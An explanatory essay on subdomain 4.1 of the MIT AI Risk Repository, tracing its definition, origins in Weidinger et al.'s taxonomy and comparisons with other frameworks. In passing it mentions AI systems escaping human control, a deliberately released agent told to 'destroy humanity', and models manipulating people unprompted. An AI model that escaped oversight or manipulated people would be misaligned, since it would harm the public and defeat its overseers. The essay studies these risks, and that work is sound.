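# Disinformation, Surveillance and Influence in AI Risk Taxonomies: The MIT AI Risk Repository's Subdomain 4.1 and Its Alternatives

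## What does subdomain 4.1 of the MIT AI Risk Repository cover?

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms, or their causes, into named categories. Dozens now exist for artificial intelligence. A company can use one as a checklist before it releases a product, an auditor can use one to decide what to test, and a regulator can use one to work out what a vague word like "harm" in a law should cover. But two taxonomies may define a category such as "privacy" differently, or one may devote a chapter to a danger that the other leaves out.

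The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that researchers copied from published frameworks to help compare them, along with two taxonomies for sorting the risks. One category, subdomain 4.1, is called "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". These are fairly different activities, so it helps to define the terms before describing what the category covers.

### The terms

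Disinformation is false or misleading information spread deliberately. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes a clear example from New Hampshire. Investigators found that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, hired a man to make a deepfake (a synthetic recording that imitates a real person), and that a company called Life Corporation then sent it out in automated phone calls. The caller ID data falsely pointed to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

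Misinformation is false or misleading information that a person or system produces or spreads without intent to deceive. A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine produces misinformation. The same false statement would be disinformation if someone meant it to deceive.

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people or the gathering of data about them. A police force that runs face recognition on a city's cameras to log who attends protests is conducting surveillance, even though it has told nobody anything, true or false.

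Influence at scale means organised attempts to shape the beliefs or behaviour of large groups. These attempts may use true or false content, and may work through targeting or censorship. For example, a ministry can influence the public without publishing anything, by using software to delete every post about a strike.

Surveillance differs from disinformation, propaganda and censorship because it collects data on what people do rather than changing what they see and hear. It connects to the other three when somebody uses that data to decide what to show to whom.

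### How the Repository works

Researchers at MIT FutureTech maintain the Repository with colleagues at the University of Queensland. The first version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) listed 777 risks from 43 documents. By the time *Patterns* published the work in 2026, the Repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers found these documents by searching academic databases and preprint servers, following citations in both directions, and asking experts to suggest any that were missing.

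The repository includes only broad, English-language frameworks, and excludes taxonomies confined to one type of risk, location or industry. This matters more for subdomain 4.1 than for some other categories, because the repository covers the large specialist literatures on propaganda and state surveillance only as far as general AI frameworks draw on them.

Some source documents sorted risks by how they arise, and others by the kind of harm they cause. These categories did not map onto each other, so the team built two classifications instead of the one it had planned.

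The Causal Taxonomy deals with how a risk arises, and has three parts:

- Entity: does the source present the risk as the result of a decision or action by a human or by an AI system?
- Intent: is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing some goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
- Timing: does the risk occur before or after the AI system's deployment, meaning its release to end users?

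Each part also has a third option, "Other", for sources that are ambiguous or that describe more than one possibility.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. The team adapted it from a taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, and it now has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Subdomain 4.1 is one of three under malicious actors and misuse. In the paper's numbering, the other two are 4.2, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3, which covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

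Researchers code each risk extracted into the database by comparing its wording with the taxonomies' category definitions and assigning it to a category. They code the risk as written in the source, without guessing at unstated intentions. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but each risk goes only into the single most relevant category. Their own example of a risk that could fit two domains is AI-generated disinformation, which bears on both misinformation and malicious use, so this rule is especially important in deciding which risks fall under 4.1.

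The repository's team publishes updates under the name MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), Version 1 came out in August 2024, Version 2 added 13 frameworks in December 2024, Version 3 added nine in April 2025, and Version 4 added another nine in December 2025. That brings the total to 74, so the *Patterns* figures describe Version 4. In August 2026, the Initiative's index of its site for AI assistants still listed the December 2025 update as the latest.

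In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page still gave older totals of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks, which fit Version 3. The Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page also numbers fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3, the reverse of the paper. Subdomain 4.1 has the same number and nearly the same wording in both.

### The definition

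Nearly every phrase in the one-sentence short definition of 4.1 affects which risks the subdomain covers. The definition begins with "using AI systems", which presupposes a user, so a model that goes wrong on its own does not fit well, whatever it produces.

The sentence then lists "large-scale disinformation campaigns", "malicious surveillance", and automated, targeted and sophisticated censorship and propaganda. Subdomain 4.1 therefore covers more than deliberate lies, since only disinformation has to involve falsehood. Propaganda can consist of carefully chosen true statements, and censorship removes statements.

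The scale requirement is looser than the title suggests. "Large-scale" modifies only disinformation campaigns, and "at scale" in the title could apply to all three nouns or only to "influence". Neither phrase has a threshold. A single deepfake recording that reaches thousands of telephones is presumably large-scale because of its audience. An AI system that follows one dissident for a year affects few people, but a coder would have no firm basis in the text for excluding it.

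The last element is the aim, "manipulating political processes, public opinion, and behavior". It makes more sense to read these as alternatives, because a literal "and" would require all three at once and exclude most of what the category is evidently meant to include. "Behavior" is then by far the broadest of the three, since much human activity aims at changing what other people do.

Whether surveillance for other purposes meets the definition depends on which activities the aim clause governs. The natural grammatical reading is that it governs every activity in the sentence. The definition then clearly covers a secret police force that scans camera footage for protesters to frighten them into staying at home. It does not clearly cover an insurer that tracks drivers through their phones to set premiums, a police force that scans footage for a burglar, or a man who uses face search to find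 a former partner. The insurer might hope to make people drive more slowly, but calling that manipulation is a stretch, and the search for the burglar may not even be malicious. If the clause governs only censorship and propaganda, the man looking for his former partner also qualifies, unless the word "scale" excludes him.

The longer description in the paper's supplement suggests a fairly broad reading of subdomain 4.1. In it, Slattery and colleagues describe the mass collection of personal data, and states that use AI for "illegitimate domestic surveillance campaigns" and for oppression and control. They do not require that the surveillance aim to change anyone's opinion. This description counts as evidence because they used the short and long descriptions together to define each subdomain. Surveillance for political control is clearly included. The wording seems to exclude surveillance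 for profit or out of private obsession, though a coder who has to pick one subdomain may still choose 4.1 because no other subdomain has "surveillance" in its name.

The word "malicious" is also imprecise. The supplement uses "illegitimate" and "nefarious" as well, but gives no test for any of the three. Two coders who disagree about whether a particular government's monitoring is legitimate could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in 4.1.

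### The longer description

The supplement better explains why these activities are grouped together. Voice cloning, deepfakes, text generation and data-gathering tools have become cheaper and easier to use, and they run on modest hardware, so more people can get them, including people with bad intentions. The supplement argues that this changes who can do harm and how much, not that propaganda and spying are new.

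The argument is roughly that AI makes false messages more convincing and lets senders tailor them to individual recipients. Mass surveillance also used to need a great many human analysts, whereas machine-learning tools can link and process large datasets far more cheaply and make predictions from them without human involvement. Together, these developments allow microtargeting, in which someone gathers data on a person's views and online behaviour, infers what is likely to persuade that person, and sends a message to match. Because microtargeting uses surveillance to influence people, it is the strongest reason in the text for a joint category.

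The subdomain also covers censorship. An operator can use AI to block topics or voices it dislikes while also using AI to spread propaganda or false information about how an election works. People who see only what the operator allows may form wrong or incomplete beliefs, and those already in power find it easier to stay there.

The examples do not always match the short definition. To show how AI personalises disinformation, Slattery and colleagues describe phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into handing over money or passwords, sometimes using a relative's cloned voice. This illustrates the technique, but a thief after a bank password is not trying to influence public opinion, so the case looks more like fraud. The supplement also lists financial advantage among the usual motives for disinformation, whereas the short definition includes only manipulation. On both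 points, the long description is broader than the short definition.

Most of the passage describes what AI could do. The only dated event is the 2016 referendum in which Britain voted to leave the European Union. According to Slattery and colleagues, a network of over 10,000 "AI-powered political bots" distributed fake and hyperpartisan news during that campaign. They cite a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz and a 2019 journal article by Bastos and Mercea, *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*.

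The phrase "AI-powered" may not be accurate. A bot in this sense is just an account that software operates, and a short script that reposts other people's messages on a timer is enough to make one. The title of the Bastos and Mercea article mentions a botnet and user-generated news, which suggests that people wrote the material, and it mentions neither AI nor fake news. The supplement doesn't explain what the AI in these bots was supposed to do. This matters because 4.1 covers only the use of AI systems, so ten thousand simple scripts would fall outside it even though they would be influence at scale. The sentence is best treated as the supplement's own assertion, and it is poor evidence that AI played any part in the referendum.

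### One entry through both taxonomies

For example, the database contains a risk called "Making disinformation cheaper and more effective", from a 2021 paper on language models by Weidinger and colleagues. The entry describes people who use a language model to produce misleading content on purpose.

Under the Causal Taxonomy, the entity is human because the harm results from people deciding to deceive. The intent is intentional because deception is the outcome they expect from pursuing their goal. The timing is post-deployment because they are using a finished model.

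The entry belongs in subdomain 4.1 of the Domain Taxonomy, though this classification takes more thought. Its content is false, which suggests domain 3, misinformation, but subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information, covers systems that inadvertently generate or spread it, and the falsehood here is deliberate. That leaves domain 4. The entry has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, which excludes 4.2, and it concerns campaigns aimed at the public more than cheating particular victims, which counts against 4.3.

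Because of the single-category rule, the entry then appears nowhere else, so someone who filters the database for domain 3 to find everything about AI and false information will miss it. The coding also depends on the source's wording. If the source had stated that language models may produce false political claims, without mentioning intent, the same coder following the same rules would probably have recorded an AI entity and subdomain 3.1.

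### What the figures count

In the 2026 version, 4.1 accounts for 6% of the risks in the database, up from 5% in the first version. The share of documents with at least one risk in 4.1 rose from 41% to 51%, and it is now one of five subdomains that more than half of the documents mention. This increase came from the documents that the team added later. In the paper's table of documents, about 19 of those 31 have an entry in 4.1, compared with 17 of the original 43.

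The causal codes for the entries in 4.1 are lopsided.

| Factor | Coding of entries in 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human 72%, AI 11%, Other 17% |
| Intent | Intentional 89%, Unintentional 0%, Other 11% |
| Timing | Post-deployment 90%, Pre-deployment 0%, Other 10% |

The definition more or less guarantees the zero for unintentional harm, because a category that requires an aim to manipulate cannot easily include accidents. A coder who met an accidental version of the same harm would put it in another category. The figures for the entity are more informative, because the definition would lead one to expect nearly 100% human. Presumably the 11% comes from entries in which AI "can generate propaganda" and the person giving the instructions isn't mentioned, and the coders took that wording literally. Since 6% of the database is on the order of a hundred entries, a percentage point in this table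 is about one entry.

More importantly, all of these numbers count descriptions of risks. If ten frameworks list the same risk of deepfakes in elections, the database gains ten entries, even if no such deepfake ever changes a vote. The 72% therefore measures how often authors present these risks as the work of humans, not how much of the actual harm humans cause.

Reported incidents are distributed quite differently from the risks in the Repository. The AI Incident Database has automatically classified just under 1,000 incidents using the same Domain Taxonomy, placing 84 under 4.1 and 193 under 4.3, fraud and scams. In the Repository, these subdomains contain 6% and 5% of risks. Fraud had an even larger share in an earlier count in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, at 329 of 426 incidents involving malicious actors. Although 60% of the Repository's documents discuss cyberattacks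 and weapons, these can account for at most six of the 283 incidents that the AI Incident Database places in domain 4.

The incident counts are also biased, because they include only events that somebody noticed and reported. Fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone, but the targets of a successful influence operation or covert surveillance may never learn of it. The true ratio of 4.1 to 4.3 incidents could therefore be higher than 84 to 193, though neither database shows by how much.

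Slattery and colleagues state that the Repository could not capture how likely or serious each risk is. For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts to judge severity directly.

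## How was subdomain 4.1 derived from Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy?

Slattery and colleagues adapted a taxonomy of risks from language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text which words are likely to follow others. The taxonomy came from a team mostly at the AI company DeepMind. It listed disinformation and surveillance as separate risks, but after two rounds of revision they shared a subdomain.

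### The original taxonomy

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues published the longer version of their taxonomy first, as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, where a model reveals or infers private or sensitive facts; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, unequal access and environmental harm. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

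Weidinger et al. covered only the harms of operating a language model. They left out harms from training, risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and models that combine language with vision or robotics. Because of this last exclusion, surveillance in their taxonomy could include a program that reads messages but not one that recognises faces in camera footage.

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) keeps the six areas under slightly different names and shortens the discussion for a conference. It still gives the total as 21 risks, although its headings list only 20.

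Both versions separate "observed" risks from "anticipated" ones. The 2021 version tags each risk as one or the other, while the 2022 version puts anticipated risks in their own subsections and discusses them more briefly. The 2021 version classifies all four malicious uses as anticipated, and the 2022 version reclassifies only disinformation as observed.

The change seems to reflect a shift in the meaning of "observed" rather than new evidence. The 2021 report had already cited all three works that the 2022 paper uses as evidence for disinformation. In 2021, a risk stayed anticipated if further work was needed to show it happening in the real world. In 2022, the test was whether the risk had "already been evidenced in LMs", which a demonstration can pass without any real campaign. So the tag means roughly that someone had shown a language model could write convincing disinformation.

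### The four malicious uses

The proposed risk is mainly that language models could make disinformation cheaper to produce. A model writes hundreds of drafts and a person picks the usable ones, which may be cheaper than paying people to write them. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers expected human writers to remain cheaper. A campaign could mislead the public, push up a share price, or flood a website so that a fringe opinion looks like a majority one.

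Weidinger et al. cited evidence that human raters could not distinguish some model-written fake news from human-written fake news. They also cited a college student who made headlines by producing fake news with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. According to their 2021 report, the student's post reached first place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. As an example of false majorities, they cited a 2017 US public consultation that automated submissions had undermined. This shows that the tactic was already in use, though the 2017 bots did not use large language models.

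Surveillance depends more on sorting text than on writing it, and a language model could do much of the reading that human analysts once did. In the fuller account Weidinger and colleagues gave in 2021, someone shows a model a few examples of the text they are looking for, and the model picks out similar text with high accuracy. This works for hate speech, and it could work for political dissent. In their invented example, a user asks a model to flag any criticism of the government in a text, and the model complies. Cheaper detection also makes targeted censorship cheaper. People who expect surveillance may also censor themselves, which is known as a chilling effect.

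The evidence for this came from related uses. Language models matched or beat human baselines on a standard test of language understanding, and they detected up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed. Neither example involved hunting dissidents, just as the student on Hacker News wasn't running a propaganda campaign, so by the looser standard of 2022 the team could arguably have marked surveillance as observed as well.

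The remaining two uses are fraud and cyberattacks. A fraudster could fine-tune a model on someone's messages to impersonate them, or use a model to keep up a conversation with a victim. An attacker could use a coding model to produce malware that changes its own features to escape detection.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues also put some political messaging under the fraud heading. They suggested that a campaign could simulate individual voters, test messages on the simulations, and send whatever worked best, which they connected to microtargeting. This placement is a little awkward for 4.1, because microtargeting is the best reason in the Repository's supplement for joining surveillance to influence.

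Fraud is one of the uses that the team only anticipated, and it has clearly occurred since. By 2024, Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google had analysed about 200 reported misuses of generative AI from a 15-month period, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse from Real World Data*. The AI Incident Database also contains many fraud cases. It has very few cases of cyberattacks or weapons use, though a company that finds malware on its network often can't tell whether a model helped to write it. The database's count for 4.1 combines surveillance with disinformation, so it doesn't show how many cases involve surveillance.

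### Why misinformation stayed apart

Weidinger and colleagues put misinformation in a different area because it arises without malicious intent by the user. Language models produce it because they learn which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence, such as the common phrase "Pigs fly", may be false. Training only on true sentences would not solve this. In the 2021 report's example, a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may also assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

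For misinformation, Weidinger et al. suggested changes to the model, such as having it look up documents or cite sources. These changes would do little to stop a propagandist who wants to produce false text. For malicious uses, they recommended controlling who gets access to the model and monitoring what people do with it. The Repository kept the division between misinformation and malicious uses in its subdomains 3.1 and 4.1.

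### Best-fit framework synthesis

The Repository's taxonomy was developed from this one using "best fit" framework synthesis, a method from health research. Reviewers choose an existing framework that looks suitable, define its categories and code their material with it. They then look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, and add or change categories to cover them. *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and Cooper, 2011) applies the method to 20 papers about how adults viewed taking substances that might prevent bowel cancer. The review began with 14 themes from an existing model and ended with a more elaborate model with additional themes.

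The method is fairly quick because reviewers only need to create new categories for data that don't fit the starting framework. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, thought it might be especially suitable for urgent policy questions. Its disadvantage is that the starting framework shapes the result.

Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, faced this problem when they reviewed employees' views of workplace stop-smoking programmes. They found five equally relevant publications, which drew on three theories. They had no empirical grounds for preferring one publication, so they built their starting framework from all five. Two reviewers then coded every study independently.

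Slattery and colleagues started from the taxonomy in Weidinger et al.'s 2022 paper. They chose it because the paper and its companions were among the most cited in their review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and its creators had refined it over several publications. These are sensible reasons, though the first is slightly circular. If later taxonomies borrowed from a famous one, it will fit them well whatever its merits. The team also had to code the 2021 and 2022 papers and a 2023 follow-up, so some risks fitted the starting framework because they came from it.

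Slattery and colleagues accept that a starting framework acts as a "lens". Their rule of coding each risk as it was worded helps them interpret individual risks, but it helps less in deciding which categories should exist.

### How the label changed

One author coded a first set of 100 risks and discussed the results with a colleague. The most common kinds of risk that did not fit Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy were failures and security weaknesses in AI systems themselves, which led to a seventh domain and several new subdomains. The four categories of malicious use became three.

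| Stage | Where disinformation went | Where surveillance went |
|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy | Making disinformation cheaper and more effective | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| After 100 risks | Disinformation and manipulation at scale | No category in the domain named it |
| After 200 risks | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | The same category |
| After all 777 risks | Name unchanged, definition added | The same category |

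The supplement does not explain why surveillance disappeared in the first round. Perhaps few of the first 100 risks involved it, or perhaps the coder thought it fit under privacy or manipulation. The changes in that round were generally meant to accommodate risks that had no subcategory, but surveillance already had one.

In the second round, the same author coded another 100 risks and rechecked the first 100. Surveillance returned, now as part of 4.1, and "influence" replaced "manipulation". The only reason Slattery and colleagues give for changing labels in this round is that many of their documents dealt with AI other than large language models. They therefore widened several labels to include actions other than generating text. That reason fits a broader name, since face recognition produces no text. But it doesn't explain why surveillance belongs with disinformation, because the team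 could have widened the original surveillance category and left it where it was.

The author then coded the remaining 577 risks, and the name stayed the same. The team wrote the short definitions only at this stage, while another author used the coded risks to write the longer descriptions. All 777 risks in the first version had therefore been coded before 4.1 had a short definition. That definition is partly a summary of what one person had already put in 4.1, which may be why it doesn't quite match the longer description.

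Those 577 risks are weak evidence that the category is sound, because the method mainly detects risks that fit no existing category. Two very different risks can fit the same broad category without the method flagging the difference. The team did split another subdomain at this stage, because it mixed AI systems' behavior with their capabilities. All the co-authors saw the revised taxonomy and evidently did not think 4.1 needed splitting too.

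Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably, so it is unknown whether other people would use the category in the same way. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author has both extracted and coded the risks in each update since Version 2. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that having two people do this work would reduce the risk of error.

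### The case for and against the merger

The main benefit of subdomain 4.1 is that it provides a single category for political control. Suppose a government tries to break up a protest movement by scanning private messages to find the organisers, deleting their posts and spreading false stories about them. Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy would divide this campaign between two risks, whereas 4.1 covers all of it. This is convenient because each risk in the Repository must go in one category.

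The original 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues also gives some support for the grouping, because it lists damage to public discourse as a harm of both disinformation and surveillance. Censorship links surveillance to the control of information, since a censor has to find dissent before deleting it. Miles Brundage and colleagues had already grouped surveillance with persuasion and deception in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

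Many risks in the Repository's privacy subdomain are accidental leaks, so only 13% of its entries describe intentional harm, compared with 89% in 4.1. This is a good reason to keep surveillance among malicious uses rather than move it to privacy. It does little to justify merging surveillance with disinformation, because the malicious-use domain could have had four subdomains, as it did in Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy.

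The merger also joins activities that work differently and hurt different people. Disinformation requires a system that produces convincing content, while surveillance requires one that sorts or matches data. Disinformation harms the people who believe it and anyone it defames, but surveillance can harm someone who never received a misleading message, such as an organiser whom the police arrest at home. Detecting synthetic text might help with disinformation but would not protect the organiser, who needs limits on what the police can collect and search.

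Some remedies for disinformation can worsen surveillance. Weidinger and colleagues recommended monitoring how people use language models, but they also noted that telling a disinformation campaign from entertainment may require knowing the user's intentions, and that obtaining this knowledge could threaten privacy. A company that analyses every customer's prompts to catch propagandists reduces one risk in 4.1 while building a system that could be used for surveillance, which is another. If its safety checklist has only one item for 4.1, the company can mark it complete without noticing the conflict.

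Losing the observed and anticipated tags is less serious than it seems, because the 2022 tags relied on a loose standard and the team expected many of them to go out of date. The more lasting problem is that totals for 4.1 can't show how the evidence for each activity has changed. But the Repository keeps the original wording of every risk, so a researcher who wants separate figures can sort the roughly one hundred entries by hand.

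## How do other taxonomies group disinformation, surveillance and influence?

A report on AI and security put surveillance and disinformation in one category six years before the Repository appeared. A 2023 paper on catastrophic risks mostly separated them. The frameworks that the EU and leading AI companies now use cover manipulation, or did until recently, but have no category for surveillance. Much of this disagreement arises because the taxonomies sort by different things.

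### Sorting by what an attack threatens

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) has 26 authors and grew out of a workshop at Oxford. Its definition of malicious use covers any practice intended to compromise the security of an individual, a group or a society. The report considers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competing groups that neglect safety to get ahead.

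"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divides attacks into three domains. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, and physical security concerns people and infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out just policies by legitimate means.

Brundage and colleagues' political security category covers surveillance (such as analysing data collected in bulk), persuasion (such as targeted propaganda) and deception (such as doctored video). These methods have little in common, but they can all make it harder for citizens to argue about public affairs, as when a government uses surveillance to arrest protest organisers or a campaign floods a forum with lies. This is arguably a better reason to group them than the microtargeting argument in the Repository's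 supplement, because it also covers surveillance that isn't used for persuasion. Brundage and colleagues make the microtargeting argument too, and note that public social media profiles already predicted personality reasonably well.

The prediction that AI will change threats in three ways starts from two properties of AI systems, efficiency and scalability. A trained system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times.

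- Existing threats expand. More people can afford a given attack, they can carry it out more often, and targets that were not worth the effort become worth it.
- New threats appear. Most people cannot convincingly imitate another person's voice, but speech synthesis can. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
- The typical character of threats changes. Attackers used to choose between reaching many people crudely and reaching a few with care. AI weakens that trade-off, so attacks should become more effective and more finely targeted. They should also be harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

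One of the report's political scenarios follows Avinash, a man angry about cyberattacks and corruption. He reads online stories about them, not realising that some are fake. He posts long rants calling for street protests, then orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. When Avinash objects, the officer replies that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

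The scenario mainly illustrates the first and third changes. Few police forces would assign an analyst to one annoyed office worker, but software can monitor everybody cheaply. Brundage and colleagues note that existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but that many authoritarian states found it too expensive to use the data efficiently. The scenario also includes disinformation, since fake news feeds Avinash's anger, but the surveillance system would work just as well if everything he read were true.

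Only one of the six political scenarios is about surveillance. The others are fake videos of leaders, personalised disinformation in swing districts, the use of AI to find influential people and bribe or mislead them, floods of distracting information, and platforms that steer what their users see. Most of the countermeasures likewise protect public debate in democracies, for example by detecting forgeries or limiting how fast an account can post. Encryption helps against surveillance, but Brundage and colleagues thought that stopping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI would be even harder.

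One of their suggestions, that platforms keep out bots by making people prove their offline identity, would make someone like Avinash easier to find. Weidinger and colleagues' proposal to monitor users has the same drawback.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the three domains overlap. They cite the hacking of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, a digital attack with political effects. They put impersonation with synthetic speech under digital security when the aim is to get into a system, but a fake video of a politician under political security.

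The report is not among the Repository's 74 documents, so its resemblance to 4.1 did not come from the team coding it. This gives the grouping a little independent support, but later frameworks that the team did code may have borrowed from the report. Slattery and colleagues may have excluded the report because it covers only malicious use, since they rejected some documents at the final screening stage for focusing on a single category of risk. Their search may also have missed the report.

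### Sorting by the cause of a catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort risks by their causes. Malicious use is the intentional cause. The others are competitive pressure between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. The chapter on malicious use has four parts:

- Bioterrorism, in which AI helps people without expert training to make and spread dangerous pathogens.
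- Unleashing AI agents, in which someone deliberately releases an AI system to pursue dangerous goals. The example is ChaosGPT, a 2023 project whose instructions included "destroy humanity". It lacked the ability to plan far ahead and did no serious damage.
- Persuasive AIs, which covers disinformation and manipulation.
- Concentration of power, which covers surveillance and permanent political control.

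The discussion of persuasive AIs begins with systems that write a different lie for each person and talk to millions of people at once. Some users also treat chatbots as friends, so whoever controls a chatbot could use that trust and the personal data it gathers to spread disinformation. As false content spreads, people may retreat to a few sources they still trust, giving more power to whoever runs them. A government could then censor information through a fact-checking system that corrects most errors accurately but gives false answers about the government's human rights violations. In the worst case, people would share too few beliefs to cooperate on common problems.

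Hendrycks and colleagues treat surveillance separately, partly as a reaction to the first three dangers. They worry that a government that fears engineered pandemics, dangerous AI agents and disinformation might overcorrect by watching everyone closely and restricting powerful AI to a trusted few, which could entrench a totalitarian regime. Such regimes have needed very large numbers of willing officials, but AI could let a small group monitor a population. Regimes have also often fallen at moments of weakness such as a dictator's death, and an AI system could keep one running through the succession.

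Hendrycks and colleagues call this "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Surveillance fits this distinction fairly well, but disinformation fits it less well. They write that persuasive AI could flood society with falsehoods if many people have it, and could let governments control what people hear if only a few do. They therefore discuss propaganda and disinformation again in the part on concentration of power.

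The paper is inconsistent about the division. Its executive summary lists three malicious uses instead of four, and the third, "propaganda, censorship, and surveillance", is very close to 4.1. The chapter's introduction pairs censorship with surveillance, but the chapter itself discusses censorship mainly under persuasive AIs. The paper is therefore weak evidence that these activities need separate categories.

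Its discussion of remedies gives a stronger reason to put disinformation and surveillance in separate categories, because combining them obscures a trade-off. Restricting access to the most capable models would hinder a terrorist or a small propaganda group, but it would also leave those models with the governments and corporations that could abuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues want to balance access to AI with governments' surveillance powers, keeping monitoring to the minimum needed to make the risks negligible.

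Hendrycks and colleagues focus on catastrophes that harm vast numbers of people, and on disasters from which humanity could not recover, including extinction and permanent dystopia. A faked phone call before one election matters to them mainly as a small example of something that could grow. An oppressive surveillance programme that voters can end a few years later also falls well short of the scenario they describe, however much harm it does in the meantime. Both cases can qualify for subdomain 4.1 without threatening civilisation.

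The same focus brings in some unintended harms. AI systems can learn racist and sexist views from their training, and widespread use of such systems could entrench today's moral errors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects, and that many people at the time would not have seen them as a problem. They discuss this under malicious use, the category they define by intent, apparently because it is another way for control over AI to become permanent.

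The Repository codes the paper under both 4.1 and 6.1, which covers power centralization, and cites it on surveillance and censorship in the longer description of 6.1. Each risk gets only one subdomain, so the paper must have supplied at least one entry to each of the two. The risk from persuasive AIs probably went to 4.1, and concentration of power to 6.1. If so, someone who filters the database for 4.1 to find surveillance risks would miss the paper's main discussion of surveillance.

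The two subdomains also have different criteria. Slattery and colleagues define 6.1 as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly distributed benefits and greater inequality. It does not require a malicious user or an attempt to manipulate anyone. The material on persuasive AIs could also have gone in 3.2, which covers the loss of "consensus reality" (a phrase Hendrycks and colleagues use too), or in 5.1, which includes malicious actors who exploit people's trust in AI systems.

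### Manipulation without surveillance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Influence and Manipulation" comes under malicious use, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) lists it with criminal activity, cyberattacks and biological threats. Surveillance is not one of the listed malicious uses, but it may not have been deliberately excluded, since a long report can discuss surveillance without giving it a category.

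The EU's framework has more practical force. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. For each such model, signatories must examine four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

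The Code text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition is narrower than 4.1 because it leaves out surveillance, and broader because it could include a model that manipulates a single finance minister. In the Repository, that case would more naturally go under 4.3, which includes targeted manipulation for personal advantage.

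The Code's definitions of weapons and cyber risks mention malicious actors, but this definition does not. "Strategic" implies that somebody or something has a purpose, but the wording seems to fit a model that manipulates people without being instructed to better than 4.1's wording does.

The appendix that lists the EU's risks does not name surveillance, but it gives privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and concentration of power as examples of what companies should consider when looking for further risks. A company could therefore identify surveillance as a systemic risk, but the Code does not require it to examine surveillance specifically. The drafters based the four specified risks on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk and on international approaches, and gave no separate reason for leaving surveillance out. One possible reason is that a systemic risk must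 be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Face recognition and location tracking work without such a model, though one might help with reading private messages on a large scale.

Two leading companies made opposite decisions about persuasion within about five months. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking dangerous capabilities, had categories for persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision in April 2025 that focused on severe harm and no longer included the persuasion category.

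Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its work on technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from. Mowshowitz found the argument unpersuasive. He also reported that output from OpenAI's own model o3 described it as coherent but "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring the category, although a model's output is not much evidence for or against a policy.

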